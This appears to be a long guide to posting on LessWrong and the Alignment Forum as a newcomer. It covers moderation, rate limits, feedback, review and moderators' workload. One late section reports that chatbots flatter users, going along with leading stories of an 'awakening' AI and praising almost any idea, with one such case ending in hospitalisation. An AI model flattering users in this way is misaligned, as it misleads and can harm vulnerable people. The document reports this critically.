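The 2023 list has no separate item for fiction, but one moderator said he couldn't tell from the first few paragraphs whether a story was good and didn't have time to read all of it. He preferred that newcomers first post something easier to evaluate. A colleague was more open to stories but feared the moderator was right.

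### Three rejected AI submissions

LessWrong's moderation log from about mid-2024 includes the opening lines of many rejected submissions. Two posts and a comment from the log illustrate the reasons for rejection. The explanation for each is inferred from its opening lines and may differ from what the moderators told the author.

#### An essay on AI and human values

The essay opens with the claim that rapid advances in AI have "prompted significant discourse" about whether AI systems fit human values and ethics. It then turns to the challenge of making increasingly sophisticated systems act ethically.

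The essay's most obvious fault is its unclear introduction. Nobody on LessWrong would dispute the first two sentences, and after reading them a moderator knows the topic but not the claim. If the essay makes a definite claim later, the author could move it to the top and delete the background, which regular readers already know. That would take less than an hour.

But people often open this way because they plan to survey a subject rather than argue for something. In that case the moderator would probably also have ticked the box for basic content. The author would have to read until they found one point they disagreed with somebody on, then write only about that.

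#### A question prompted by a film

In the second post, the author says they have been thinking a lot, may have watched *Avengers: Age of Ultron* too often, and have a question. They mention some experience with how people currently build AI. The log cuts off the text before the question appears.

This is friendly and honest, and would be fine in conversation. But a moderator with a queue needs to see the question in the title or first sentence, and the author could put it there in five minutes. The bigger risk is that a question inspired by a film about an AI turning on its makers already has several well-known answers. The author could find out by spending an evening with introductory material. If they were still puzzled, they could ask in the open thread, where nobody would expect as much preparation as for a post.

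#### A comment claiming that alignment is impossible

The commenter says that alignment between two different entities is "logically impossible by definition" for many reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that the problem is intractable and undecidable.

The likely problems are muddled reasoning and missing basics, not the introduction, which states the claim clearly. The opening uses "by definition" without defining alignment. If two aligned entities must want exactly the same things, no two people are aligned either. Most researchers use "alignment" in a weaker sense, such as an AI reliably trying to do what its users intend.

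In computer science, a question about programs is "undecidable" if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every possible program. Many questions about how programs behave are undecidable in this sense, so the comment is close to a real argument. But it can still be possible to build one particular program and show that it behaves well, as engineers do for some safety-critical software.

The author could improve the comment in an hour by keeping one reason and defining two words. They would need to read about the standard reply to find out whether it defeats that reason. They might end up with a narrower claim that would be worth discussing, for instance that no general test could certify every AI system as safe.

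### Contesting a decision

According to the 2023 announcement, an author can object to a decision by messaging the moderators, raising it in an open thread, or writing a full post if they want a larger argument about moderation. The moderators promise to listen but don't guarantee that they will change their minds. They say they may not have paid close enough attention, in which case the decision could be easy to change.

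Only the first route is much use to a newcomer with nothing approved, because a moderator would also have to approve their open thread comment or their post about moderation. Approved users can raise the case for them if they happen to find it in the rejected content section.

Authors who receive the notice about suspected language-model text must message the team and convince it that they are real people. Even then, the moderators may not allow the original post. A useful appeal against a rejection for another reason would name that reason and quote the sentence that answers it, because a busy moderator can check one sentence quickly.

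### Automatic rate limits

After approval, a newcomer may still face limits on using the site. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (Raemon, 2023) introduced caps that software applies to accounts with low or negative karma. The caps depend on total karma and on "recent karma", the net votes from other people on a user's last 20 posts and comments. Most of the stricter caps also depend on how many different people have downvoted that recent work.

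The thresholds below are those in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* as of 25 January 2025.

| Karma | Different downvoters needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | No minimum | 3 comments a day and 2 posts a week |
| Total −1 or lower | No minimum | 1 comment a day and 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | No minimum | 3 comments a day |
| Recent −1 or lower | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
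| Recent −5 or lower | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent −15 or lower, total 500 or lower | 4 | 1 comment every three days |
| −30 or lower on the past month's work, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 comment a week |
| Recent −15 or lower | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Recent −30 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent −45 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post every three weeks |
| Recent −60 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post every four weeks |
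| Latest post −15 or lower | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Latest post −45 or lower | 5 | 1 post every three weeks |

A note in the announcement restricts the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, but several lines in the list, including the one for −5 recent karma, don't state that condition. The message for first-time commenters also gave the starting limit as one post a week instead of two. The public source code determines which limits the site applies, and a user reported that the moderation page also displays them. Authors should check one of these before relying on a number.

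#### A week at slightly negative karma

Suppose a newcomer's total karma is −2 after one poorly received comment. They can publish at most one comment a day and one post every two weeks, though they can still work on drafts in the meantime.

Replies under the author's own post count toward the limit of one comment a day. If five readers ask questions on Monday and the author answers one each day, starting that day, the last reader gets an answer on Friday. This is probably the most painful part of the limit for someone who posted to learn from the discussion.

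The allowance can rise quickly, to three comments a day and two posts a week, if readers' upvotes bring the total back to zero. But with a recent score of −15 from at least four downvoters, the same person could write only two or three comments a week.

#### Complaints about the limits

A single downvote can limit a newcomer with zero karma to one comment a day. Most of the escalating limits require several downvoters, but the limit at −1 karma has no minimum number. A moderator overlooked this exception when assuring a critic that one downvote can't limit anyone because the system requires several downvoters. Raemon defends the −1 limit by arguing that new users with negative karma are more likely to be spammers or confused about the site. He compares the limit to getting caught in a spam filter, and apologises to people who posted in good faith.

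Experienced users have had trouble with the limits too. One worked out that a few strong downvotes from the person they were arguing with could be enough to limit them. Raemon agreed that requiring a minimum number of downvoters hadn't worked as well as he had hoped. Frequent commenters collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their work, so they already meet the minimum when someone strongly downvotes them. Another user objected that their last 20 comments went back months, so they already commented too rarely for a limit meant to cool down heated exchanges to slow them much.

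A user could also escape a limit by writing dull comments that nobody votes on, until the unpopular ones are no longer among their last 20. Raemon had noticed this and warned that moderators could manually impose a stricter limit on anyone who tried it.

Some people think the system punishes disagreement. Raemon accepts that this happens occasionally, and that weak posts tend to gain karma if they agree with most of the site and lose it if they don't. He points out that strong criticism does very well. For a long time the site's most upvoted post was Karnofsky's critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Still, a beginner with an ordinary objection gets less tolerance than one who agrees.

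### Rejection compared with downvotes

The moderators argue in the announcement that the possibility of rejection should make newcomers less afraid to post. Without review, many strangers might downvote a bad first post. Instead, one moderator rejects it and explains why, which the moderators describe as "no harm done". They add that people who worry about being rejected probably won't be.

The rate limits make this argument stronger than it is in the announcement. Users can't vote on a rejected post, so it can't lower its author's karma to −1, which would limit them to one comment a day. But users can still downvote a post that moderators approve.

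Rejected posts also stay on a public page, and some people read them. One reader of the announcement went through them and said their eyes hurt, but that they respected the moderators more. Others argued at length about a single rejected comment, which they had good reason to object to, and about what its author must have been thinking. Still, most rejected work probably gets far less attention than it would have had on the front page.

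The claim about worried people is plausible. The public section has contained a Chinese article on an English-language site and a video message addressed to Yudkowsky, and someone who reads the instructions carefully is unlikely to submit either. A careful newcomer's chances should therefore be better than the one-in-five rate of spring 2023. Nobody has published figures showing how much better they are, and even a careful newcomer can write something that an introductory text already covers.

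Quick feedback is the weakest part of the case for posting as practice. An author who is told that a post "doesn't quite meet the bar" learns only that it failed. The explanation sent with rejections of weak posts about AI is more helpful, but moderators send the same text to people whose posts fail in quite different ways, so an author can't tell from it whether their argument was old, unclear or wrong.

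Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Habryka has written that LessWrong has something closer to case law than to laws, because every clear rule attracts people who push right up against it. He also thinks moderators owe explanations to long-standing users but mostly not to new ones, who have invested little in the site. This is a reasonable way to run a forum with few moderators, but it conflicts with telling newcomers that they can submit freely because they will learn from the answer.

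The advice to have a lower bar for posting is therefore sound for a short first submission, because someone whose 500-word post is rejected with a template message has lost only an afternoon's work. The announcement warns against writing thousands of words only to hear that the post has a serious problem, and an author who has spent a month on an essay has good reason to be nervous.

### Getting a post onto the Alignment Forum

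The Alignment Forum selects posts separately and more strictly. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit a post there directly instead of waiting for someone to promote it from LessWrong. According to the forum's FAQ, the team decides within three days and gives at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. Authors can follow pending submissions on their profiles, according to the forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success* page.

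In the meantime, anyone can discuss the submission on LessWrong, and if several Alignment Forum members join in, the team takes this as a sign that the post belongs on both sites. The FAQ says that submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, but this description predates the stricter first-post review of 2023, so a newcomer should expect to pass that review first.

An author can message or email the team to ask them to promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. Once someone promotes it, the author may answer comments on it there without being a member.

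Alignment Forum membership is harder to get, and for years its criteria were hard to discover. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a moderator describes three usual routes: writing LessWrong comments good enough for promotion, doing alignment work that the moderator already knew and liked, or attending an event whose participants the team wanted as members. The moderator expected to judge people by reading their comments and asking "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to say what made a comment helpful. One new member asked why they had been approved, because others wanted to know how to join.

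*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes how one of its co-authors, an interpretability researcher, applied for membership twice through the website in 2020. The second application mentioned their research and that they were partway through a doctorate. They received no reply to either. When their co-author contacted a moderator that December, the moderator suggested posting on LessWrong for promotion to the Alignment Forum. The two declined and used the co-author's account instead, so the researcher could not reply to comments on their own work.

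A moderator replied that the form had only ever collected information. The team had considered the researcher and decided that the researcher would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references to qualify. He conceded that the moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability, and blamed the poor communication partly on an informal chat that his colleague hadn't treated as an official request.

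The researcher accepted that the standard could be high, but pointed out that the reply was clearer and stricter than anything on the application form. They asked for an acceptance rate or examples of people who had qualified. They also expected other academics to react badly on hearing that the way into an AI safety forum was to post on a rationality site and hope somebody noticed.

The moderator resisted a queue with feedback on every submission, which he thought would need two or three full-time staff. He also rejected trial memberships, because people hate losing what they already have. But the direct route of August 2021 is a queue in which each submission gets at least one sentence of feedback. This addresses the complaint about waiting and hoping, at least for individual posts. The FAQ still gives no acceptance rate or examples of successful members, so someone who wants membership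 has little to aim for beyond getting several posts promoted.

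## Getting feedback and learning from it

A new post may get votes, comments or a note from a moderator, or it may get no response. Authors can easily read too much into any of these, especially after spending a weekend on the post.

### Reading the response

Karma gives an author a rough idea of whether voters were glad to see the post. It doesn't show which part they liked or how many of them read to the end. Hovering over a score shows the number of votes, which helps a little. Ten points from 25 votes suggests that readers were divided, while ten points from six votes suggests that a few people liked the post.

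Writers seem to care more about the proportion of upvotes they get than the number. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, asked 66 people how they would feel about getting various numbers of upvotes and downvotes on a comment. The proportion of upvotes explained 92% of the variation in the average answers, while the number of upvotes explained 41%. Someone with 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes will probably feel worse than someone with five upvotes and no downvotes, though both have a net score of five.

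Authors see agreement votes on readers' objections and on their own replies, but not on the post. If readers disagree with a reply that makes three claims, the author can't tell which claim they rejected. Agreement votes on an objection show that other readers share it, but those readers may not have checked it either.

A substantive comment is usually more useful than any score because it shows what at least one reader took the post to mean. The user Jsevillamol and a co-author wrote a post explaining why quantum computing is not a promising approach to alignment. Afterwards, some people asked Jsevillamol why he thought quantum computing was useful for alignment. They had taken the post to mean the opposite of what it argued, so he knew that something had gone wrong with the explanation. But a single comment can be wrong or eccentric, and the commenter may have read only the first half of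 the post.

A moderator's note about a particular post is worth taking seriously, but a template message may have little to do with the post. In 2023 a moderator limited how often one newcomer could post, then looked at her work in more depth after she complained. He found her comments mostly fine, removed the limit, and explained that the message she had received was mostly a template and wasn't a strong claim about her writing.

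Silence is the hardest response to interpret. When Gordon Seidoh Worley, an established contributor, proposed a method for choosing between approaches to AI safety, few people discussed it. He couldn't tell whether they disagreed, found it too obvious or had some other reason. Charlie Steiner, another regular, got no feedback on one of his posts. A beginner who hears nothing therefore has little reason to conclude that the idea is bad. Asking one suitable reader a direct question makes more sense than publishing the same argument again.

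### A worked example

Suppose a researcher publishes the invented post about planted hints. In one small model, the instruction to mention every influence had raised mentions of the hint only from 19 of 48 cases to 23 of 50. The researcher was 75% confident that the rise on new questions would be below 20 percentage points.

After a week the post has 14 karma from nine votes, and two readers have objected. The first points out that the instruction came at the top of a long prompt, so a small model may have lost track of it. This comment has 11 karma and an agreement score of +8. The second reader relabelled all 98 answers without knowing which had the instruction, and found mentions in 17 of the 48 answers without the instruction and 27 of the 50 with it. That comment has 3 karma and no agreement votes.

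The author has replied to the first objection: "The position shouldn't matter. Models just can't report what influences them." The reply has 4 karma and an agreement score of −9.

The second objection is the most serious, although it has the fewest votes. On the new count, the share rises from 35% to 54%, a difference of 19 points instead of 6. The reader's labels are also more trustworthy, because the author knew which answers came with the instruction when labeling them. With so few cases, chance can shift the result a lot, so the author should lower the probability that the true difference is below 20 points from 75% to about 55%.

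The author and the reader must have labeled at least six answers differently to get these two counts. The author should read those answers and work out what each person counted as a mention. If the reader accepted vague phrases such as "given the context", the two may need to agree on a definition and have a third person label the answers again.

The first objection is another possible explanation for the result. Its agreement score of eight doesn't show that it's right, but the author can test it in an evening by moving the instruction to the end of the prompt. Until then, the post should say where in the prompt the instruction was.

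Readers gave the author's reply a negative agreement score, and they were right to. The post described one instruction and one small model, but the reply is about all models. Readers may have objected to either of its two sentences, and the author had no evidence for either. The best response is to withdraw the reply in a new comment and leave the old one visible so that the discussion still makes sense.

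The 14 karma gives no reason to change anything. Nobody complained about the structure or the prose either, so the author can leave those alone and update the status line:

> *Epistemic status, updated after comments: I'm now 55% confident (previously 75%) that, on new questions for the same model, the instruction would raise the share of answers that mention the hint by less than 20 percentage points. A reader who relabelled the answers blind found a rise of 19 points, where I had found 6. I tried the instruction only at the top of the prompt, and it might work better elsewhere.*

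### Asking before publishing

If the second reader had done this check a week earlier, the author could have corrected the figure before anyone repeated it. Authors can get some of this help early by sharing a draft.

Readers don't have to be experts to give useful feedback. In *Seeking beta readers*, Karnofsky asked for people who had little background in his topics and hadn't discussed them with him. He gave them about a week with a draft and a feedback form. These readers often showed him that something was wrong with how he was presenting an idea. A beginner's friends can do this too, if the beginner asks them what the main claim is and where they got lost. Asking whether they liked the draft will mostly produce encouragement.

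Experts need a narrower question, because "Any thoughts on my draft?" requires a busy researcher to read the whole thing and decide what matters. For the planted-hints post, a new researcher could write to someone who ran one of the earlier experiments and ask, "I put the instruction at the top of the prompt. Would that make the test unfair to a small model?" The expert can answer in two sentences without opening the draft, and can see from the question that the new researcher has read their work.

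A private question can also get an answer from someone who wouldn't write a public review. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, has said that he gives authors private feedback, usually on papers. He said making it public would be perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. Shah was talking mostly about people whose views he already knew, so a stranger will probably get fewer replies.

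LessWrong has also paid for a professional editor, Justis Mills, to read drafts. He set out the terms in *PSA* (2025). Users with at least 100 karma can open a chat with him using a button at the bottom of the post editor. They can ask about anything from typos to whether the argument makes sense or the post suits LessWrong. The service is free to authors, and Mills aims to reply within about a day. He has no fixed limit on requests, and in four years only one person had been asked to slow down.

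Authors can also use the service for crossposts if they plan to post the finished piece on LessWrong. An earlier notice, *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*, invited people to send a Google document, or an idea with no draft, through the site's chat button or by email.

The 100-karma requirement excludes most newcomers, who arguably need the service most. The threshold on the EA Forum was 200, according to Mills's version of the announcement there. Anyone with too little karma can still try emailing a short question, but shouldn't count on a full edit.

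Authors should check that the button is still there, because a service like this can depend on one person. On the EA Forum, a staff member called Aaron used to read anyone's draft for free. He explained in an update to *Editing available for EA Forum drafts* that he stopped in December 2021 because he was leaving his job. He called the service "widely-demanded" but wasn't sure his employer would hire someone to continue it.

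According to *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users*, many people ask Mills, LessWrong's editor, for proofreading or clearer language. In the comments on his announcement, one user says Mills pointed out several habits they can now avoid in all their writing. Another learned to replace vague uses of "this" and "that". A third got the feedback they wanted and thought of further edits, but other things came up and they still hadn't published the draft. Mills can follow most technical posts but doesn't claim to be an alignment researcher, so his approval is weak evidence that an alignment argument is right.

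### Organised review of alignment posts

Unlike academic journals, the Alignment Forum doesn't require posts to be reviewed. In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to change this. Shimi's *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021) describes their plan to review many posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official review process. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project but didn't run it.

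Several authors volunteered their own work for criticism. johnswentworth wanted the forum to keep tolerating incomplete ideas, but he thought authors who were confident in a finished idea should be able to invite people to try to refute it. He offered five of his own posts. Shimi suggested a similar review that authors could request for polished research and that would earn the post a peer-review tag.

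Daniel Kokotajlo asked for a review of his post about what AI could do with a trillion times more computing power, because it had received less feedback than he expected. The group reviewed it, and the review drew 21 comments, so the project gave at least one author the discussion he wanted.

It didn't lead to the official process its founders had hoped for. About two years later, a member of LessWrong's team wrote in *Review AI Alignment posts* that many people still wished the field had more review. The team member had hesitated to set up a central process, partly because researchers didn't share standards of quality and partly for lack of time to maintain it. The post instead encouraged researchers to use the LessWrong Review, in which users review posts from an earlier year and vote on the best. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts that year.

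Shah doubted that this would work. He thought much alignment writing was confused or asserted things without arguing for them, and that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix that. He also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worthwhile instead of checking the details, as he wanted. One commenter replied that reviewers needn't be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

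Another reply pointed out that checking the details is probably most useful soon after publication, whereas a work's importance may be easier to judge two years later. By the time the LessWrong Review reaches a beginner's post, the beginner should have moved on to other work. One commenter in the same exchange thought LessWrong had plenty of review of whether research is worth doing, but little of its methods and details. An author can ask for the latter in the post itself, for example by writing "Please check how I labelled the answers."

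### Research on other sites

Researchers studying feedback on news sites, question sites and Wikipedia have mostly measured whether people came back or how others rated their next contributions. These are indirect measures of whether anyone learned to reason better.

#### Votes

Cheng and colleagues analysed 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites, including CNN and the gaming site IGN, to find out what happens to people's writing after a bad score. Simply comparing popular and unpopular commenters wouldn't show this, since the unpopular ones may have been worse writers all along.

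So they trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired commenters with similar histories who had written comments of nearly identical predicted quality, where readers had rated one comment well and the other badly. This produced 35,640 pairs on CNN.

After a bad rating, the predicted quality of a commenter's next three comments fell. Good ratings had no consistent effect on quality. Compared with before, commenters wrote about 30% more often after a bad rating, 20% more often after a good one, and about 15% less often after getting no votes. Badly rated commenters also downvoted others more in the following week.

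The results are suggestive, but the model's predictions correlated only weakly with actual votes, at about 0.22, so two comments matched on its ratings could have looked very different to readers. If one commenter was in a bad temper and readers noticed, their next comments might have been worse even without the downvotes.

The commenters were also experienced, with about 600 earlier comments each on CNN. A "bad" rating meant only that a comment was in the bottom quarter for its site, and on Breitbart a comment with 96% upvotes could be close to that group.

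LessWrong's rate limits would stop many heavily downvoted newcomers from posting more often. The finding that authors didn't improve after upvotes probably applies better to LessWrong, because an upvote gives an author no more information there than on CNN. Cheng and colleagues didn't study written replies, and suggested that feedback might have more influence when it comes from someone the author trusts.

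#### First replies

Joyce and Kraut, in *Predicting Continued Participation in Newsgroups* (2006), followed 2,777 newcomers to six online discussion groups. Of those who got a reply to their first post, 56% posted again, compared with 44% of those who didn't. Neither the tone of the reply nor whether it answered the newcomer's question made a detectable difference. People who asked questions or wrote longer posts were more likely to get replies, and they may have been keener to begin with. Still, a short answer to a first question takes little time and may be enough to keep a beginner posting.

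#### Help with drafts

An experiment on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other technical questions, is closer to LessWrong's editing service. *We Don't Do That Here* (Ford, Lustig and colleagues, 2018) describes a month-long mentoring programme on the site. When novices were about to post a question, the site offered them a chat room where experienced users commented on the draft. Mentors suggested adding context, formatting the code properly and changing wording that regulars would dislike. Mentored questions scored on average 50% higher than others.

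Many Stack Overflow questions get very few votes, so a 50% increase in score may be less than one extra point. Ford's dissertation, *Identity-Based Signals and E-Mentorship to Support Engagement in Online Programming Communities* (2019), reports that novices chose whether to accept help after pressing the button to post. Those who accepted may have been more patient or careful than those who declined.

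The Stack Overflow mentors' corrections resemble the help a beginner needs with a post's opening or epistemic status line. An experienced LessWrong user can see in a minute that a draft never states its claim. But a wrong step in an alignment argument may take hours to find, and the Stack Overflow result gives little reason to expect a quick chat to fix it.

#### Friendly invitations

The Teahouse is a page on the English Wikipedia where experienced editors politely answer newcomers' questions. To test it, researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation sampled people who had registered within the past 48 hours and made at least five edits. They invited 11,674 of these newcomers and left a randomly chosen 3,092 uninvited, according to Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015).

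In the first results, invited editors were more than 10% more likely to have made at least one edit three to four weeks later, and at least five edits between two and six months later. But the researchers had planned six such comparisons, and these two narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048 and 0.031). If the invitation did nothing and the six tests were independent, chance would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The published paper, *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018), reported that invited editors stayed at a higher rate in both the short and the long term, whether or not they had been very active at first.

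Later experiments were less encouraging. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) describes how researchers at a Cornell University lab tested welcome messages on 57,084 new French Wikipedia accounts. They found no significant effect on whether people edited within a week, and offering a human mentor in the message made no significant difference. The researchers suggested that the Teahouse result might be a false positive caused by multiple comparisons, though they noted that the Teahouse study had tested a slightly different approach. *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors* (Bayer, 2024) reviews a large trial of a homepage designed to help new editors get started, which also found mostly no effect.

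A friendlier automatic message on LessWrong would therefore probably change little. None of these experiments tested what happens when someone reads a newcomer's work closely and replies to it, which is the feedback beginners are told to post for.

### Rejection or a run of downvotes

In 2023, one newcomer told LessWrong's moderators that being downvoted and criticised on their first posts had been jarring. The newcomer accepted that the posts weren't good enough, but thought some friendly advice would have helped them improve much more. They would rather have had a clear rejection than "death by a thousand cuts", and didn't want readers to downvote rejected posts as well. They suggested that moderators mark promising rejected work so that volunteers could help improve it.

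*Predicting length of membership in online community "Everything2" using feedback* lends this some support. It covers almost ten years of records from a site where users write and rate short articles. The response to a person's first contribution was the strongest factor explaining how long they stayed. One negative response at the start made no significant difference, but a series of them made people more likely to leave. A rejection is a single negative response, whereas a weak post that gets approved can bring a dozen. However, the people who got a series of bad responses may have left simply because they were a poor fit for the site.

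Newcomers don't always find rejections clear either. Another newcomer submitted a proposal for measuring alignment and, by his account, first heard that it was too simple. He added detail, then heard that it was too complex and cut it back. The moderator then said he wouldn't read the proposal closely enough to judge the idea, and that no version was likely to be approved as a first post. The newcomer didn't want to write about something else just to unlock his account. He raised the matter in an open thread and says he was banned for it.

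He then complained on the EA Forum, where a reader told him that his thoughts seemed scattered and the post was very hard to follow. He thanked the reader for "honest, genuine feedback" and agreed that the paragraphs could be in a better order. This is only his side of the story, but the reader's two sentences gave him something he could fix, which he felt he hadn't got from several rounds with the moderators.

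### Groups that come with readers

A beginner can avoid depending on strangers for feedback by joining a group whose members have agreed to read each other's work. The Inkhaven residency, first held in November 2025 on Lightcone's campus in Berkeley, brings writers together for a month and requires each to publish a post every day. Residents can get advice from experienced writers and from one another. The daily deadline gives them plenty of practice finishing posts, but leaves little time to run an experiment or read ten papers before writing a critique of them.

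Research training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, are slower than posting. But a mentor who sees someone every week can notice repeated mistakes, which someone commenting on a single post can't. The beginner who complained about attitudes absorbed from LessWrong changed their mind during such a programme, after watching how researchers worked.

Success stories from these groups don't show how much the feedback helped. Organisers choose participants who already seem promising, and a residency that requires daily posts attracts people who like to write.

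*Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers' Response to Feedback in Online Communities* (Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues, 2018) reports that joining as a cohort changed how newcomers reacted to feedback. The evidence comes from one observational study and two randomised experiments with people editing Wikipedia articles. Results from people who joined alone may therefore not apply to a residency.

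Someone who can't join a programme can set up a small version of one. If three beginners each write one short draft a fortnight, each will have two drafts to read every fortnight. They will miss things that an expert would catch, but they can tell each other which sentences they didn't understand, and after a few months they will know each other's habits.

### Signs of progress

One sign of progress is that objections become more specific. Early on, readers may ask what the author means or suggest introductory reading. If readers later dispute the choice of control group, they have understood the claim and think it's worth checking. The author can also write down the objection they expect before posting, then compare it with the comments. If the objections keep surprising them, they haven't yet learned to read their own work as a critic would.

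Better predictions are another sign, and an author can measure them. For each claim that turns out true or false, they square the difference between the probability they gave it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. An author who was 80% confident in ten claims, of which five were true, scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If they are 70% confident in the next ten and seven are true, they score 0.21. Ten claims are too few to rule out luck, and choosing easier claims would also lower the score, so it helps to keep the full list of claims.

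The clearest sign that an author is learning from feedback is probably that they have dropped a view and can say which comment or result changed their mind. Someone who has published twenty posts without withdrawing anything probably chooses claims nobody can test or doesn't take objections seriously, though they may be unusually careful.

Rising karma is weaker evidence that an author is reasoning better, because it can also come from choosing popular topics, writing better titles or agreeing with most of the site. Authors should worry if they check the score before reading the comments, or if they leave out a doubt because it would spoil a good sentence.

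Repeating one idea is also a bad sign. The newcomer with the alignment measure kept trying to publish the same proposal, changing its length and layout several times. An author in this position could write a short post on a different question and return to the first idea later. If they can't think of another question, they probably need to read more before they post again.

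## What a rising number of newcomer posts costs moderators and readers

Moderators have to open every newcomer's submission, while readers spend time only on the ones moderators approve. When submissions increase, moderators can protect readers by rejecting more posts, but they will also turn away more good newcomers.

### Visits, submissions and published posts

Figures for LessWrong's growth measure several things. Visitors who only read don't take up anyone else's time, but moderators spend time on newcomers' submissions, and everyone who opens a published post spends time on it.

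| Period | Visits | Submissions | Published posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | About twice as many as a year earlier | About nine comments and a few posts rejected a day | No figure |
| 2024 | Many activity measures below their 2023 peak | No figure | No figure |
| Mid-2025 | No figure | About 30 new users to check each morning, sometimes 60 | No figure |
| 2025 as a whole | 4.2 million users and 22 million page views | New content more than tripled | 748 in November |
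| February 2026 | No figure | No figure | 507 |

In spring 2023 the moderators were spending a couple of person-hours a day on moderation while also building new tools for it. One of them wrote that the team couldn't keep reading carefully and giving good feedback as submissions grew, even if it worked on this full time. Lightcone Infrastructure later attributed the surge mainly to the launch of ChatGPT and two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky. By late 2024 it considered the surge over.

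In December 2025 Habryka reported a larger increase, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65% more visits and page views. New content had more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on generated text. The team had redesigned its moderation page, which cut processing time by about 40%. If three times as much material takes 60% as long per item, total processing time still rises by 80%.

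The number of published posts seems to have grown much less. Of the 748 posts in November 2025, 212 came from writers at the Inkhaven residency, who had to publish daily. The other 536 are close to the 507 that one user counted for February 2026. Lightcone Infrastructure had earlier credited its work on the site with about 30,000 additional posts over seven years, or roughly 360 a month. Different people made these counts in different ways, but they suggest that moderators kept most of the increase from reaching readers.

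### Authors who think they have awakened an AI

In early July 2025 Raymond Arnold said that 10 to 20 new users a day were sending a new kind of post, about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a language model. The writing usually looked AI-generated. The evidence was typically a conversation in which the user had prompted the model to play an AI that was becoming aware.

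Arnold's number is rough. A colleague's table put the average for the previous month closer to eight a day, up from less than one in earlier periods. This puzzled Arnold, who was checking about 30 new users each morning and rejecting most of them for generated text. He thought he might be counting several kinds of submission together, or that submissions might be piling up when the team put off checking them. The table also left out that month's 80 comments. By early 2026 he remembered his original figure as 15 to 20.

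Chatbots may be sending these people to LessWrong. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post this sort of discovery, and every one included LessWrong. Some of the tests used accounts with no history, so the chatbots weren't just picking up the user's own interests. ChatGPT also listed the Alignment Forum. Habryka, too, believes that language models direct hundreds to thousands of visitors to LessWrong every day, though nobody has asked the posters how they found the site.

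Another user had reasoned that if LessWrong alone was getting 10 to 20 such people a day, the number worldwide must be enormous. But if these chatbot recommendations send a large share of them to the same few sites, the total could be much smaller. The user accepted this as mildly good news.

Arnold wanted a post that might talk such authors out of their belief, and Justis Mills, the site's editor, wrote one that month. Mills explains that a language model first learns to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring things about the writer. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly. Someone who asks leading questions about an awakening AI therefore tends to get replies that fit that story. Mills quotes a person who had wondered hypothetically whether a chatbot was conscious and ended up in a mental health facility.

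He also warns authors with less dramatic beliefs that a chatbot will praise almost any coherent idea. He advises them to write the idea in a few sentences without help and show it to people.

One reader replied that Mills's post had saved their life. A commenter doubted that flattery could explain why AIs in these conversations often choose the name "Nova", because the choice seemed too specific. Another thought Mills was addressing two audiences at once, since someone who believes they have woken an AI is unlikely to ask whether they may use it for translation.

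By early 2026 Arnold was seeing fewer of these posts and more that looked like research. A typical author had spent months with ChatGPT on experiments that removed parts of a model or altered its internal signals. They often said they weren't an expert but had tried in good faith to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The team disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

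The description also fits many honest first projects in interpretability, which is bad news for beginners. A moderator can recognise a story about an AI awakening in seconds, but may need to read an entire experiment before deciding that it has no point.

Later in 2026, two new users in one week said Claude had told them that talking to its creators was important, and they asked for help posting Claude's message. Arnold was fairly confident this was role-play too. He felt worse about simply turning these users away, because they seemed worried about doing the right thing and he could imagine a future model for which the claim was true.

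### Why the bar depends on volume

In 2023 Ruby Bloom argued that the right standard for accepting posts depends on how many people are submitting them. In his simplified model, moderators either accept or reject each post, and they sometimes get it wrong. For a given level of judgement, a higher bar lets through fewer bad posts but rejects more good ones.

When few newcomers arrive, moderators can be generous and let some weak posts through. With ten times as many, the same generosity might crowd out good conversation, and moderators may have to accept many mistaken rejections to prevent that. Bloom expected the site to become stricter, and stricter still if another wave of newcomers came.

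His argument doesn't depend on newcomers getting worse, though a falling share of good submissions strengthens it. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose 100 submissions arrive in a month, of which 20 are good. A reviewer correctly judges 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, so the site publishes 16 good posts and 16 bad ones. Then a surge brings 1,000 submissions, of which 40 are good. At the same accuracy, the reviewer lets through 32 good posts and 192 bad ones, and the share of good posts among those readers see falls from one in two to one in seven.

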